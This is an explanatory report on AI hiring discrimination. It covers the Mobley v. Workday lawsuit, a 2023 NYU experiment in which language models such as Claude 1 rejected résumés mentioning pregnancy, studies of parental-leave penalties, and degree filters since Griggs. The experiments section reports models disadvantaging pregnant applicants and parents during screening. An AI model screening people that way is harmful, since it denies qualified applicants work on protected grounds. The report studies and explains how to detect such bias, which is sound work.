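Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software thousands of employers use to collect and sort job applications, in a California federal court in February 2023. He argued that the software's AI features disproportionately screen out people aged 40 and over, as well as Black and disabled people. *Mobley v. Workday* has become a leading test of whether a software vendor can be liable for discrimination in hiring. The applicants suing Workday have no evidence as simple as that of Wendy Pincus, who exposed iTutorGroup's alleged age cutoff by changing one date on a form. No court has yet decided whether Workday's features treat older applicants worse.

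### The plaintiffs and their rejections

Mobley is a Black man in his early fifties with a finance degree and experience in banking, IT support and customer service. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out his allegations. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, and every employer rejected him. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. the same day.

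Four more people over 40 then joined the case. *Notice of Motion and Motion for Conditional Certification of Collective Action* (Mobley, 2025) describes their experience. Vanessa Knight-Bell recalled sending 180 applications to Boeing and 131 to Northrop Grumman. Sheilah Johnson-Rocha sent about 2,000, most of them to companies that use Workday. Jill Hughes received one rejection at 2:40 a.m. on a Sunday. Mobley argues that rejections at such hours show that no human read the applications.

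Workday's lawyers questioned the plaintiffs under oath, and Workday describes them less sympathetically in its brief opposing the motion. According to Workday, all four newer plaintiffs admitted applying for some jobs they were not qualified for. Knight-Bell had found a job at Target through the platform, and two others had been to interviews. Mobley could document or recall only 20 of his unsuccessful applications.

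A long run of rejections doesn't necessarily indicate discrimination. Mobley's motion cites a projection that employers using Workday would receive 266 million applications in 2023 and make 24 million offers, or about one for every 11 applications. If each application had that chance independently of the others, only about 1 applicant in 13,000 would fail 100 times in a row. But many jobs are far more competitive. The Fortune 500 company described earlier hired roughly 1 applicant in 200, and at that rate 61 percent of applicants would fail 100 times in a row. The plaintiffs therefore need to compare older applicants with younger ones.

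A rejection email sent at 1:50 a.m. is good evidence of automation but weak evidence that a trained model made the decision. The software could have applied a fixed rule, with no AI involved. Workday says employers can set its software to reject anyone who gives a certain answer, such as being unwilling to relocate.

### The three features

On November 10, 2026, Workday filed two documents that describe the features now at issue. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises them:

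- **Candidate Skills Match** compares a résumé with a job posting. It extracts the skills listed in each and tells the employer whether the match is strong, good, fair or low.
- **Spotlight** measures how well an application fits a particular vacancy.
- **Fetch** searches an employer's past applicants and suggests some of them to recruiters.

Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. An applicant whom Fetch overlooks will probably never learn that the vacancy existed.

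Each employer chooses whether to switch these features on, so an applicant who sees Workday's name on a form can't tell whether any of the features scored her.

### A vendor as the employer's agent

Federal discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint but allowed him to revise it. Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* recounts that he added the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers that use its software. The EEOC supported him, arguing that a vendor is an agent if an employer gives it significant authority to act on the employer's behalf, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*.

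Lin accepted the agent theory on July 12, 2024. She began with the text of Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act, all of which define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere had held outside companies liable when employers handed them functions that employers traditionally perform. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are such functions. Lin found nothing in the law to suggest that it matters whether a person or a program performs them.

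One of Lin's examples was a 1982 case in which the court held a company liable as an employer's agent for running a pension plan that paid men more than women based on mortality tables. She reasoned that, under Workday's argument, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer software that did the same calculation.

She also asked Workday about an imaginary vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the tool don't know this, so they don't intend to discriminate. If the law doesn't cover the vendor, nobody is liable for deliberate discrimination.

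The theory does not cover every software vendor. Lin wrote that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same reasoning would probably protect a vendor whose software only applied a customer's age limit, such as the one alleged against iTutorGroup, though the employer would still be liable. A vendor is more likely to be liable when its software helps decide whom to hire.

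Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts showing that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. Knowing about a discriminatory effect is not enough to establish intent. She let the disparate-impact claims proceed.

At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The ruling therefore established that Workday can be liable as an agent if its tools work as Mobley alleges, which he still has to prove.

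### Can older applicants claim disparate impact?

Workday also argues that the age law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. The dispute is over a clause that forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in ways that deprive "any individual" of job opportunities because of age. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that employees can use this clause to challenge practices with a disparate impact, but it did not settle whether applicants can.

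Two federal appeals courts, each sitting with its full bench, have held that job applicants cannot use the federal age discrimination law to challenge hiring rules that are neutral on their face but disproportionately exclude older people. In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2016), the company had told the recruiters screening résumés to look for people two or three years out of college and to avoid those with eight to ten years in sales. The recruiters rejected Richard Villarreal, who was 49. In *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), a 58-year-old lawyer applied for a job that required at least three but no more than seven years' experience. Both courts read the clause that allows such challenges as protecting only people who already work for the employer. The *Kleber* majority also pointed out that Congress had added "applicants for employment" to the matching clause of Title VII in 1972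 but had never added it to the age law.

The opposing argument relies on the words "any individual", which are broader than "employees". It is also based on an odd result of the narrower reading, under which an employee seeking a transfer could challenge a cap on experience but an outsider applying for the same job could not. A judge in Lin's own district accepted the broader reading in *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2017), and Lin followed that decision in a footnote to her 2024 order.

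Workday raised the point again in January 2026, and Lin rejected it on March 6. HR Dive (2026) describes her reasoning. Workday argued that Congress's failed attempts to add applicants to the law showed that the law did not cover them. Lin replied that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. Workday also relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that stopped courts from deferring to federal agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Lin found that *Rabin* had not depended on such deference. Courts may still give weight to an agency's reading that they find persuasive, and the EEOC's long-standing view that the law covers applicants persuaded her.

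Lin's ruling does not bind other courts. In the states covered by *Kleber* and *Villarreal*, which include Illinois, Florida and Georgia, older applicants who sue over the same kind of screening still cannot use the disparate-impact theory. Lin has refused to let Workday appeal early, so the appeals court for California will probably consider the question only after she has decided the case.

Even if the plaintiffs won this point, they could still lose the case. The age law lets an employer justify a practice that rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to show than the business necessity that Title VII requires. Workday or its customers would probably argue that matching skills to a job is such a factor.

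### From five plaintiffs to a collective

The federal age law allows group lawsuits only as collective actions, in which each person must opt in. A court first uses a lenient standard to decide whether to notify potential members. After the two sides exchange evidence, the court looks more closely at whether the members' claims are similar enough to hear together.

Lin allowed notice on May 16, 2025. Mobley had met a "low bar", as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) put it. The collective consists of people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and were "denied employment recommendations". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines that phrase with three conditions:

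- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

A "low" score from Candidate Skills Match could qualify. Lin left the two sides to work out whether "fair" or "good" would too.

Workday objected that the collective had no members, because its software doesn't recommend anyone. Lin pointed out that the company's website had advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". Workday also objected that the applicants differed too much in their qualifications and success rates. She answered that they shared the central question of whether the recommendation system has a disparate impact on people over 40. The alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so even an unqualified applicant can ask the court to stop the practice, though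 perhaps not claim damages.

The possible size of the collective did not change her mind. Workday had warned of hundreds of millions of potential members, on the basis that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform. (Its own evidence gives 1.1 billion as the number of applications received, and many people applied more than once.)

On July 29, 2025, Lin ruled that the collective also included applicants processed by HiredScore's features, Spotlight and Fetch, and told Workday to list the customers that had enabled them. The ruling also gave Workday a new argument against hearing the claims together, because two companies had built the three features now in the case and trained them on different data.

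### What the tools may have learned from employers

The plaintiffs claim that Workday's algorithms train only on a company's current employees and so favour applicants who resemble them. They also claim that the software detects when an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. That would be a clear case of bias inheritance, because the employer's own choices would serve as the training labels.

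Workday denies both. In its 2025 brief, it adds that the claim about current employees would not always help the plaintiffs. If more than half of a company's staff were over 40, a model that favoured people like them would help older applicants. That is a fair point about individual employers, but older applicants would still lose out on balance if most employers using such a model had young workforces. Lin gave a similar answer in 2025, writing that a common policy can have a provable net effect even if some employers show none.

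Both claims centre on Workday Assessment Connector. At a 2025 hearing, Workday's lawyers described it as a bridge to other companies' tests, but Lin noted that they had offered no evidence for this. Workday's November 2026 filing does not list the connector among the challenged features, so the plaintiffs' most specific allegations about learning from employers may have little to do with the three that remain.

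Much less is known about how those three were trained. Lin's 2024 and 2025 orders don't identify a training label for any of them. Workday's descriptions cover what the features compare, such as skills in a résumé and a job posting, but not what result they learned to predict. A model that learned from large amounts of text which skills go together might not depend on recruiters' past decisions. One trained on employers' decisions would reproduce their bias, while one trained on the performance of people they had hired could show bias reversal and favour older applicants.

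Workday told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" characteristics such as race or age. Even if that is true, the tools could respond to proxies for those characteristics. Mobley's résumé gave 1995 as his graduation year, and Lin found it plausible that software could tell from such details that he was over 40. A skills matcher could also mark down older applicants for listing outdated skills, as in the earlier example of averaged skill ratings. Nothing public so far shows that Candidate Skills Match does this.

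### Workday's argument that its customers decide

Workday's main defence is that employers make the decisions. It compares its recruiting software to Microsoft Word, an off-the-shelf product that customers use as they like. Employers can open every application, whatever the AI's output. Some review applicants one at a time, others sort them into groups and send mass rejections, and others consider only people recommended by someone they know.

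This argument has some force, because an employer that ignores the scores can't have rejected anyone because of them. But recruiters may never open the applications marked "low", and in the University of Washington experiment, people who could read every résumé still largely followed biased recommendations. Lin's theory of liability requires only that the software take part in the decision, not that it make the final one.

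How often recruiters followed the features' results probably differs between employers. Workday argues that, because of these differences, a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

### California law and the request for class actions

The plaintiffs also sued under California's civil rights law. In March 2026 Lin dismissed some of those claims but let the plaintiffs revise them. According to HR Dive, their new complaint alleges that at least one of them was rejected for jobs in California and that Workday designs and controls its tools from its California headquarters. It also makes a disability claim, alleging that the tools use signs of illness, such as gaps in employment.

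Workday again asked Lin to dismiss the California claims. At a hearing in June, she called its position "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. She suggested that if the law of its home state did not apply, Workday might be subject to the laws of every other state and of countries around the world. By June 23 she had refused to dismiss the claims, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

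State law may matter a great deal to the older applicants. In a class action, unlike a collective action, everyone who fits the class definition can be included without signing up. The federal age law doesn't permit class actions, so any age-based class would probably have to rely on state law.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The proposed classes allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday says the classes would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years.

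### Workday's replies in November 2026

In separate November filings, Workday opposed the proposed classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Lin has not ruled on either filing.

Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who opted in. Being scored is a condition of membership, so this could be a serious problem for the plaintiffs. But applicants cannot see their own scores. In 2025 Workday acknowledged that it could tell which customers had enabled AI features and that, with a customer's consent, it could retrieve an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score. Some of the missing evidence may therefore still be in Workday's systems.

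Workday also says that, of the employers named in the applicants' statements, 112 had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants reported either rejection or silence from both groups. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because applicants could report the same outcomes even if the feature lowered their chances. Suppose 100 older people apply to an employer without the feature and 10 get interviews, while 100 similar people apply to an employer with it and 5 get interviews. The feature has halved their chances, but 90 people in one group and 95 in the other would report rejection or silence, so only a comparison of rates would reveal the difference.

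### The missing age data

The plaintiffs face a more basic difficulty in showing that older applicants fared worse. They have to prove both a disparity and its cause. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the plaintiffs' own expert did not analyse age, because the data the two sides exchanged contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

The people who opted in can give their own ages, but to calculate an impact ratio, an expert also needs to know how many younger people applied and how the software scored them. Employers often don't ask applicants for a date of birth, partly to avoid accusations of age discrimination. Without those dates, it is harder to detect a tool that infers age from other information.

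In 2025 Lin suggested estimating applicants' ages from their graduation year or work experience so that the parties could send out notices. The five original plaintiffs show how unreliable this can be. Assuming that everyone graduates at 22 would give the following estimates of the plaintiffs' ages in 2025.

| Plaintiff | Age reached in 2025 | Degree date | Estimated age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derek Mobley | 51 | 1995 | 52 |
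| Vanessa Knight-Bell | 55 | 2011 | 36 |
| Richard Lieb | 54 | 2017 | 30 |
| Jill Hughes | 51 | Omitted when possible | None |
| Sheilah Johnson-Rocha | 42 | Not on her résumé | None |

The method puts only Mobley in the right age group, and he testified that he sometimes left the date off too. Knight-Bell and Lieb would count as under 40 because they finished their degrees later in life. The method also misses anyone who never went to college, as Workday points out in its 2025 brief. Less-educated older applicants would be largely absent from the analysis, even if the software had excluded them.

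Errors like these tend to hide a disparity. Suppose a tool advances 30 percent of 1,000 younger applicants and 20 percent of 1,000 older ones, an impact ratio of 0.67. If the analyst mistakes 400 of the older applicants for younger ones, the apparent rate for the younger group falls to about 27 percent and the ratio rises to 0.74. With larger errors or a smaller gap, the disparity could easily become too small to distinguish from chance. Work history can improve the estimates, but several of the plaintiffs had shortened theirs to look younger or left out dates.

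An expert with access to the features could test them using pairs of résumés that differ only in graduation year. This test would not require real applicants' ages and could help prove causation. It would not show how many older applicants the software had disadvantaged, because that depends on who applied, which employers had switched the features on and what their recruiters did with the scores.

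Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reported in late November that the date had not changed. If Lin breaks up the collective, its members can still sue individually, but few are likely to find that worth the cost. If she keeps it together, the plaintiffs will still have to show that Workday's features disadvantaged older applicants.

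## Pregnancy: résumé experiments and missing data

The data in the Workday case contain no ages, but an expert can try to estimate an applicant's age from her work history. Pregnancy is harder to study because applications rarely contain any sign of it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers added signs of pregnancy to résumés.

A screening tool could exclude a pregnant applicant or a mother in three ways. It could react to an explicit mention of pregnancy, for example in a cover letter. It could mark down the employment gap left by an earlier maternity leave. Or it could reject her for her answers about when she can start and what hours she can work. These affect different people, because a woman expecting her first child often has no gap and a mother who has one may not be pregnant now. Researchers have tested explicit mentions and gaps, but apparently not availability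 questions.

### The 2023 New York University experiment

*Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Veldanda, Grob and colleagues, 2023) reported the first detailed test of how language models treat pregnancy in a résumé. The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and the first version of Anthropic's Claude, all now several generations old.

The researchers started with a public dataset of 2,484 anonymous résumés in 24 job categories. To limit the number of queries, they ran the main test on only the 334 résumés from information technology, teaching and construction, which employ very different shares of women. They later tested Bard and Claude on all 24 categories.

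Veldanda and colleagues gave each résumé a man's or a woman's name and then made versions with an added sentence. The pregnancy version ended with "Please note that I am currently pregnant." In the parental leave version, the applicant had spent the past two years on maternity or paternity leave with two young children. The researchers acknowledge that women rarely mention pregnancy on a résumé, and they describe the sentence as a stress test. They add that hiring software might receive information about a pregnancy from other sources.

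The models then classified each résumé as appropriate or inappropriate for a job category. The task included no vacancy or competing applicants. A tool that marks a teacher's résumé as inappropriate for teaching could keep her from getting a job, but the results don't measure how much pregnancy would lower her chance of being hired.

### The equal opportunity gap

Veldanda and colleagues measured bias with the equal opportunity gap:

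gap = (share of suitable résumés accepted without the sentence) − (share accepted with it).

A résumé is suitable if it comes from the job category being screened for. If a model accepts 95 of 100 teachers' résumés for teaching, but only 65 once they mention pregnancy, the gap is 30 percentage points. This measure counts only the applicants the model ought to accept, while an impact ratio would count every applicant.

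The gaps in the three main categories, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Model and added sentence | IT | Teaching | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1, pregnancy | 27.9 | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Claude 1, maternity leave | 5.8 | 6.4 | 15.2 |
| Claude 2, pregnancy | 25.8 | 24.5 | 11.4 |
| Claude 2, maternity leave | 17.1 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| Bard, pregnancy | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Bard, maternity leave | 0.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
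| Llama 2 (13B), pregnancy | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama 2 (13B), maternity leave | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Claude 1's pregnancy gap was statistically significant in all 24 categories, ranging from 23 points in human resources to 67 in automobile jobs. Its maternity leave gap was significant in 19 categories but exceeded 15 points in only five.

Bard did much better. Its pregnancy gap was significant in one of the 24 categories, about what chance alone would produce. Its maternity leave gap was significant in eight, too many for chance to explain, so Bard treated leave less evenly than its results in the three main categories suggest.

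GPT-3.5 showed no significant pregnancy gap among suitable résumés, but the sentence still shifted the share of all résumés it accepted by 23 to 32 percentage points, depending on the category. Nearly all of that shift must have come from unsuitable résumés. GPT-3.5 normally rejected most of those, so the sentence probably led it to accept more of them, which is a mistake but doesn't exclude pregnant applicants.

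NYU Tandon's press release, *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* (2023), reports that ChatGPT was also consistently biased over parental leave, though less often than Claude. The paper only weakly supports this claim. In the main test, mentioning maternity leave changed the share of résumés that GPT-3.5 accepted by at most 3.3 percentage points.

### What reduced the bias

The experiment compared the pregnancy sentence with no sentence at all, so Claude might have been reacting partly to an odd personal remark at the end of a résumé, whatever its subject. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because Claude 1's pregnancy gap fell to between 2 and 5 points when Veldanda and colleagues added an equal opportunity employer statement to the prompt, although the remark was as out of place as before.

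The same statement only slightly reduced the maternity leave gap in construction, from 15.2 to 14.3 points. An employer that fixes one problem with a line in the prompt can't assume it has fixed a related one. The position of the pregnancy sentence in the résumé also mattered. When it was placed elsewhere, Claude 1's gaps were between 11 and 28 points.

Summarising the résumés first also reduced the bias. The researchers asked each model for a brief summary that kept the information most important for employment, then had the model classify the summary. The only significant gap left was for pregnant teachers when Claude did the classifying. GPT-3.5 mentioned the pregnancy in at most about 6 percent of summaries. Claude mentioned it in 80 to 94 percent, but the researchers found little bias even in the summaries that included it. They guess that a shorter text makes the relevant information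 easier for a model to pick out.

Bard produced no summary for 22 to 55 percent of the résumés that mentioned pregnancy, depending on the job category and the applicant's name. The gap calculation excludes those résumés. In a real hiring process, an applicant whose résumé was not summarised might be overlooked.

Veldanda and colleagues also looked for reasons in Alpaca, a small model whose inner workings they could access. They gave it the start of a sentence saying that a résumé was unsuitable "because" and looked for words that became much more likely when the pregnancy statement was included. Some completions were "She is pregnant". This shows that the model linked pregnancy with rejection, but the prompt had already described the candidate as unsuitable.

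### Gaps left by parental leave

A few months earlier, Frermann, Njoto and colleagues (2023) at the University of Melbourne had tested parental leave in *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents*. They asked ChatGPT to rate strong CVs for six occupations from 0 to 100, 30 times per CV. Men and women received equivalent ratings. Adding a gap for parental leave lowered the rating in every occupation, for fathers as well as mothers.

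Real employers have produced a similar pattern. For *Bias and Discrimination Against Women and Parents in Semi‐Automated Hiring Systems*, Njoto, Cheong and colleagues (2025) sent CVs to 211 job advertisements in the United States. Fathers with a long parental leave fared worst, followed by mothers with a long leave, and applicants without one did better. The employers used a mixture of people and software, so the results can't show which was responsible. The penalty for fathers may also depend on the job. *Parental Leave and Discrimination in the Labor Market* (Schmieder, Weichselbaumer and colleagues, 2024), a field experiment covering three occupations, found a penalty for fathers only in the male-dominated occupation, and only for long leave.

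Recruiters' reasons matter because their decisions may become a model's training data. In *Couldn't Care Less?*, D'hert, El Haj and Baert (2025) asked professional recruiters in Flanders to judge five fictitious candidates each. The recruiters rated candidates who had taken time out to care for someone below those who had worked continuously, and it made no difference whether they had cared for a child, a partner or a parent. They rated the long-term unemployed lower still. They suspected that carers had lost skills and were less committed, but above all that they would be less available for work.

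Suppose the insurer's recruiters reviewed 1,000 applications, 200 of which showed an employment gap of more than a year. They advanced 240 of the 800 applicants without a gap and 20 of the 200 with one. If the applications are otherwise alike, a model trained to predict the recruiters' decisions will give applicants without a gap a 30 percent chance of advancing and those with one a 10 percent chance.

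The files may also omit why each person was away. Suppose 80 of the 200 had been on parental leave, and the recruiters knew this from their cover letters. They rejected all 80 and advanced 20 of the other 120, or 17 percent. The model never sees the letters, so it still scores everyone with a gap at 10 percent. People who were ill, unemployed or caring for a parent are therefore penalized partly because the recruiters disliked parental leave. The penalty also looks less like discrimination against mothers, because it falls on many other people.

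A model trained on job performance could instead show bias reversal and score gaps favourably.

*Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) examines a matching system that compares skills and experience and ignores employment gaps. A gap couldn't lower an applicant's match, but the recruiter or the client company could still hold it against her afterwards.

### Little evidence on current models

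No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the pregnancy experiment on current models. The 2023 results are weak evidence about current models, since Gao and colleagues found that racial gaps disappeared or reversed in later models.

The closest recent evidence on career gaps comes from Guey and colleagues, who collected opinions from ten models. On the same scale as for age, from −2 to +2, support for the view that people with gaps perform equally well ranged from +0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to +1.78 for GPT-5.2. Three of the ten, including DeepSeek V3.2, rejected the claim that people with gaps perform worse but did not, on average, agree that they perform as well. As with age, such opinions are weak evidence of how a model treats a résumé. Language models have penalised pregnancy and parental leave in the past, but it is not known whether the ones employers use today still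 do.

### Questions about availability

An application form can exclude a pregnant woman without any model. If the insurer's form asks whether applicants can start within 30 days and rejects anyone who answers no, a woman who is eight months pregnant and plans three months' leave will be rejected within seconds. The rule looks neutral because it also rejects people with long notice periods. Unlike a résumé gap, the answer can reveal something about a current pregnancy.

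Questions about overtime, travel or planned absences can work the same way. If an employer feeds the answers into a trained model, the model may weight them according to past recruiters' worries about availability. In the Flemish experiment, a statement that the candidate could stay late and adjust her hours improved recruiters' ratings of carers but did not remove the penalty. Applicants cannot add such a statement to a form that accepts only yes or no.

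### Why applicant records can't reveal the harm

Employers have good reasons not to record pregnancy. If an employer asked an applicant whether she was pregnant and rejected her after she said yes, she could use the question as evidence of discrimination. Pregnancy also lasts only months, so an old record wouldn't show whether she was pregnant when she applied again. Researchers lack this data too. *PopResume* (2026) notes that real résumé datasets typically omit demographic information to protect privacy.

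Without that information, nobody can calculate a selection rate for pregnant applicants. In the earlier example, the insurer's tool rejected all 20 pregnant women, but the impact ratio for women as a whole was still 0.93. New York City's bias audits, which compare applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, would also miss these rejections. An employer can compare people with and without employment gaps, because the dates are on the résumé, but that groups mothers with everyone else who has been out of work.

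A paired résumé test avoids the problem because the researcher decides which résumés mention pregnancy. Suppose an investigator submits 200 women's résumés to a tool, each with and without a statement about pregnancy, and gets these results:

| Result for the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both versions advanced | 56 |
| Only the version without the statement advanced | 24 |
| Only the version with the statement advanced | 6 |
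| Neither version advanced | 114 |

The tool advanced 80 résumés without the statement and 62 with it, a gap of 9 percentage points. Its decisions differed within 30 pairs: in 24 it advanced only the résumé without the statement, and in 6 only the one with it. If the statement had no effect, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance only about once in 700 tests.

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. Investigators should therefore submit each résumé more than once, unchanged, to measure how much its score varies. A version with a harmless personal remark, a control the 2023 experiment lacked, would show whether the tool penalizes mentions of pregnancy or any irrelevant sentence. Other versions could give different reasons for the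 same two-year gap, or change only the start date.

Résumé gaps need particular care because they can affect a score for a reason the employer can defend. In the toy model for the claims job, two years of maternity leave would lower an applicant's score by nine points, four for lost experience and five for the gap itself. *PopResume* proposes separating these effects by treating disparities that arise from job-relevant qualifications as permissible and those from proxies as impermissible. The insurer would find it much harder to justify the five points for the gap than the four for lost experience.

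As with age, a paired test can't show how many people a tool has rejected. It also can't detect discrimination by an interviewer who notices the pregnancy later.

### Refusing to hire a pregnant applicant

In 1976 the US Supreme Court held that a company's disability plan could exclude pregnancy without discriminating by sex. Congress overturned that result in 1978 with the Pregnancy Discrimination Act. Under the act, an employer with at least 15 employees may not refuse to hire a woman because she is pregnant if she can do the job, and must treat her like other applicants with a similar ability to work.

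In 2022, the EEOC issued guidance telling employers that using AI didn't reduce these duties. The agency removed the guidance in 2025, but Brookings' *Gender race and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* points out that the discrimination laws didn't change.

The law addresses gaps less directly, because federal law doesn't protect parents as such. But an employer can't apply one rule to mothers and another to fathers. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), a company refused applications from women with pre-school children while employing men who had them, and the Supreme Court held that Title VII does not permit separate hiring policies of this kind. A tool that penalised only mothers' leave would raise the same problem. If it penalised both parents equally, as ChatGPT did in the Melbourne test, a woman would probably have to argue disparate impact, on the ground that more women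 than men have such gaps.

The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, in force since June 2023, matters most for questions about availability. It requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for known limitations related to pregnancy or childbirth, unless this would cause undue hardship. The act covers applicants, and an employer can't turn down a qualified woman because she would need an accommodation, which might include a later start date while she recovers from childbirth. But the employer has to know about the limitation, and she can't explain it on a form that rejects her for answering "no" to one question.

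The leading European Union case is *Dekker* (1990). Elisabeth Dekker applied to teach at a Dutch training centre for young adults and told the selection committee that she was three months pregnant. The committee considered her the best candidate, but the centre turned her down because its insurer would not reimburse her sickness benefits during maternity leave, which would have left it unable to afford a replacement.

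In *Dekker*, the EU Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. The cost to the employer was no defence, and it didn't matter that all the candidates were women. The Court also held that liability doesn't depend on fault, so an employer whose software rejected a woman for being pregnant would probably be liable even if nobody intended it. But the applicant would find it hard to establish why she was rejected, whereas Dekker had a letter explaining the reason from the centre that refused to hire her.

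## Education: degree filters and language models

Employers usually state a degree requirement in the job advertisement, so an applicant without a degree can show why she was rejected more easily than a pregnant applicant can. But she may struggle to show that the requirement is unlawful. The leading US case on this is the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971).

### The diploma rule at Duke Power

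Duke Power ran a generating station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it employed Black workers only in its Labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. In 1955 the company began requiring a high school education of anyone starting in those four departments. When it stopped restricting Black workers to Labor in 1965, it required a high school education of anyone transferring out. On the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees in the other departments to pass two aptitude tests.

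The diploma rule applied to everyone but excluded a much larger share of Black men than of white men. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. Treated as selection rates, those figures give an impact ratio of 0.35. They cover the whole state, not just the people who wanted jobs at the station, but a gap this wide would probably have appeared in that group too.

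The appeals court had upheld the rule because it found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court did not dispute that finding, and noted that Duke Power paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. It still ruled against the company, because Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices, not only the motives behind them.

The company could not show that the diploma was related to the work. A vice president testified that the company thought its requirements would generally improve the workforce, but nobody had properly studied whether they did. The company's own records suggested they did not, since white employees hired before the rule were still performing satisfactorily and being promoted without diplomas. Over 16 months in 1965 and 1966, non-graduates' share of promotions among white employees was almost the same as their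 share of the white workforce.

Few employers have such a comparison, because those that have always required a degree have no employees without one.

### When a degree rule is unlawful

US law doesn't protect people from discrimination based on education alone, so a rejected applicant has to challenge a degree requirement through its effect on a group that the law does protect.

Suppose the insurer requires a degree for its claims job, and 200 of 400 white applicants (50%) have one, but only 30 of 100 Black applicants (30%) do. The impact ratio is 30% ÷ 50%, or 0.6, and the insurer would probably have to explain why handling claims takes a degree. If 48 of the Black applicants had degrees, the ratio would be 0.96 and a claim of racial discrimination would probably fail, even if the job didn't need a degree. Title VII doesn't require employers to justify a pointless requirement that excludes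 every protected group at the same rate.

In *Griggs*, the Court put the burden on employers to show that their selection procedures are related to the job. In 2026, the Justice Department proposed presuming that they are, which would shift much of that burden to applicants, who rarely have access to performance records.

### Filters in applicant software

*Hidden Workers* (2021), by Fuller, Raman and colleagues, is the best-known survey of software filters, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The survey, a joint project of Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, covered more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in early 2020. About 63 percent of the employers used recruitment management software, and nearly all of those used it to filter or rank applicants. Employers could set the software to require a bachelor's degree, a licence or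 a certificate. Most used proxies of this kind, treating a degree as a sign of qualities such as skill and work ethic.

Among employers that already used software to filter or rank applicants for middle-skill jobs, 48 percent also rejected anyone with a career gap of more than six months. These jobs usually need some training but not a four-year degree. In the Harvard Gazette's *new study says hidden workers are being excluded* (2021), Fuller said that half of US companies had such a filter. The survey supports a lower figure. Counting the employers that didn't use software this way, the share is about 0.63 × 0.94 × 0.48, or 28 percent of those surveyed. That is still a lot of employers rejecting applicants regardless of the reason for the gap, which Fuller and colleagues note could be a difficult pregnancy.

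For middle-skill jobs, 94 percent of employers agreed that their hiring process filtered out applicants who could do the job but didn't match the exact criteria, though that figure includes those who said it happened only sometimes. A better sign of excessive requirements is that 47 percent said half or fewer of their recent middle-skill hires had met everything in the job posting. Software that enforced every requirement would have rejected some of the people these employers were willing to hire.

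Employers also tend to keep old requirements by default. When filling a middle-skill job, 72 percent reused the previous posting with few or no changes.

### Employers that dropped the requirement

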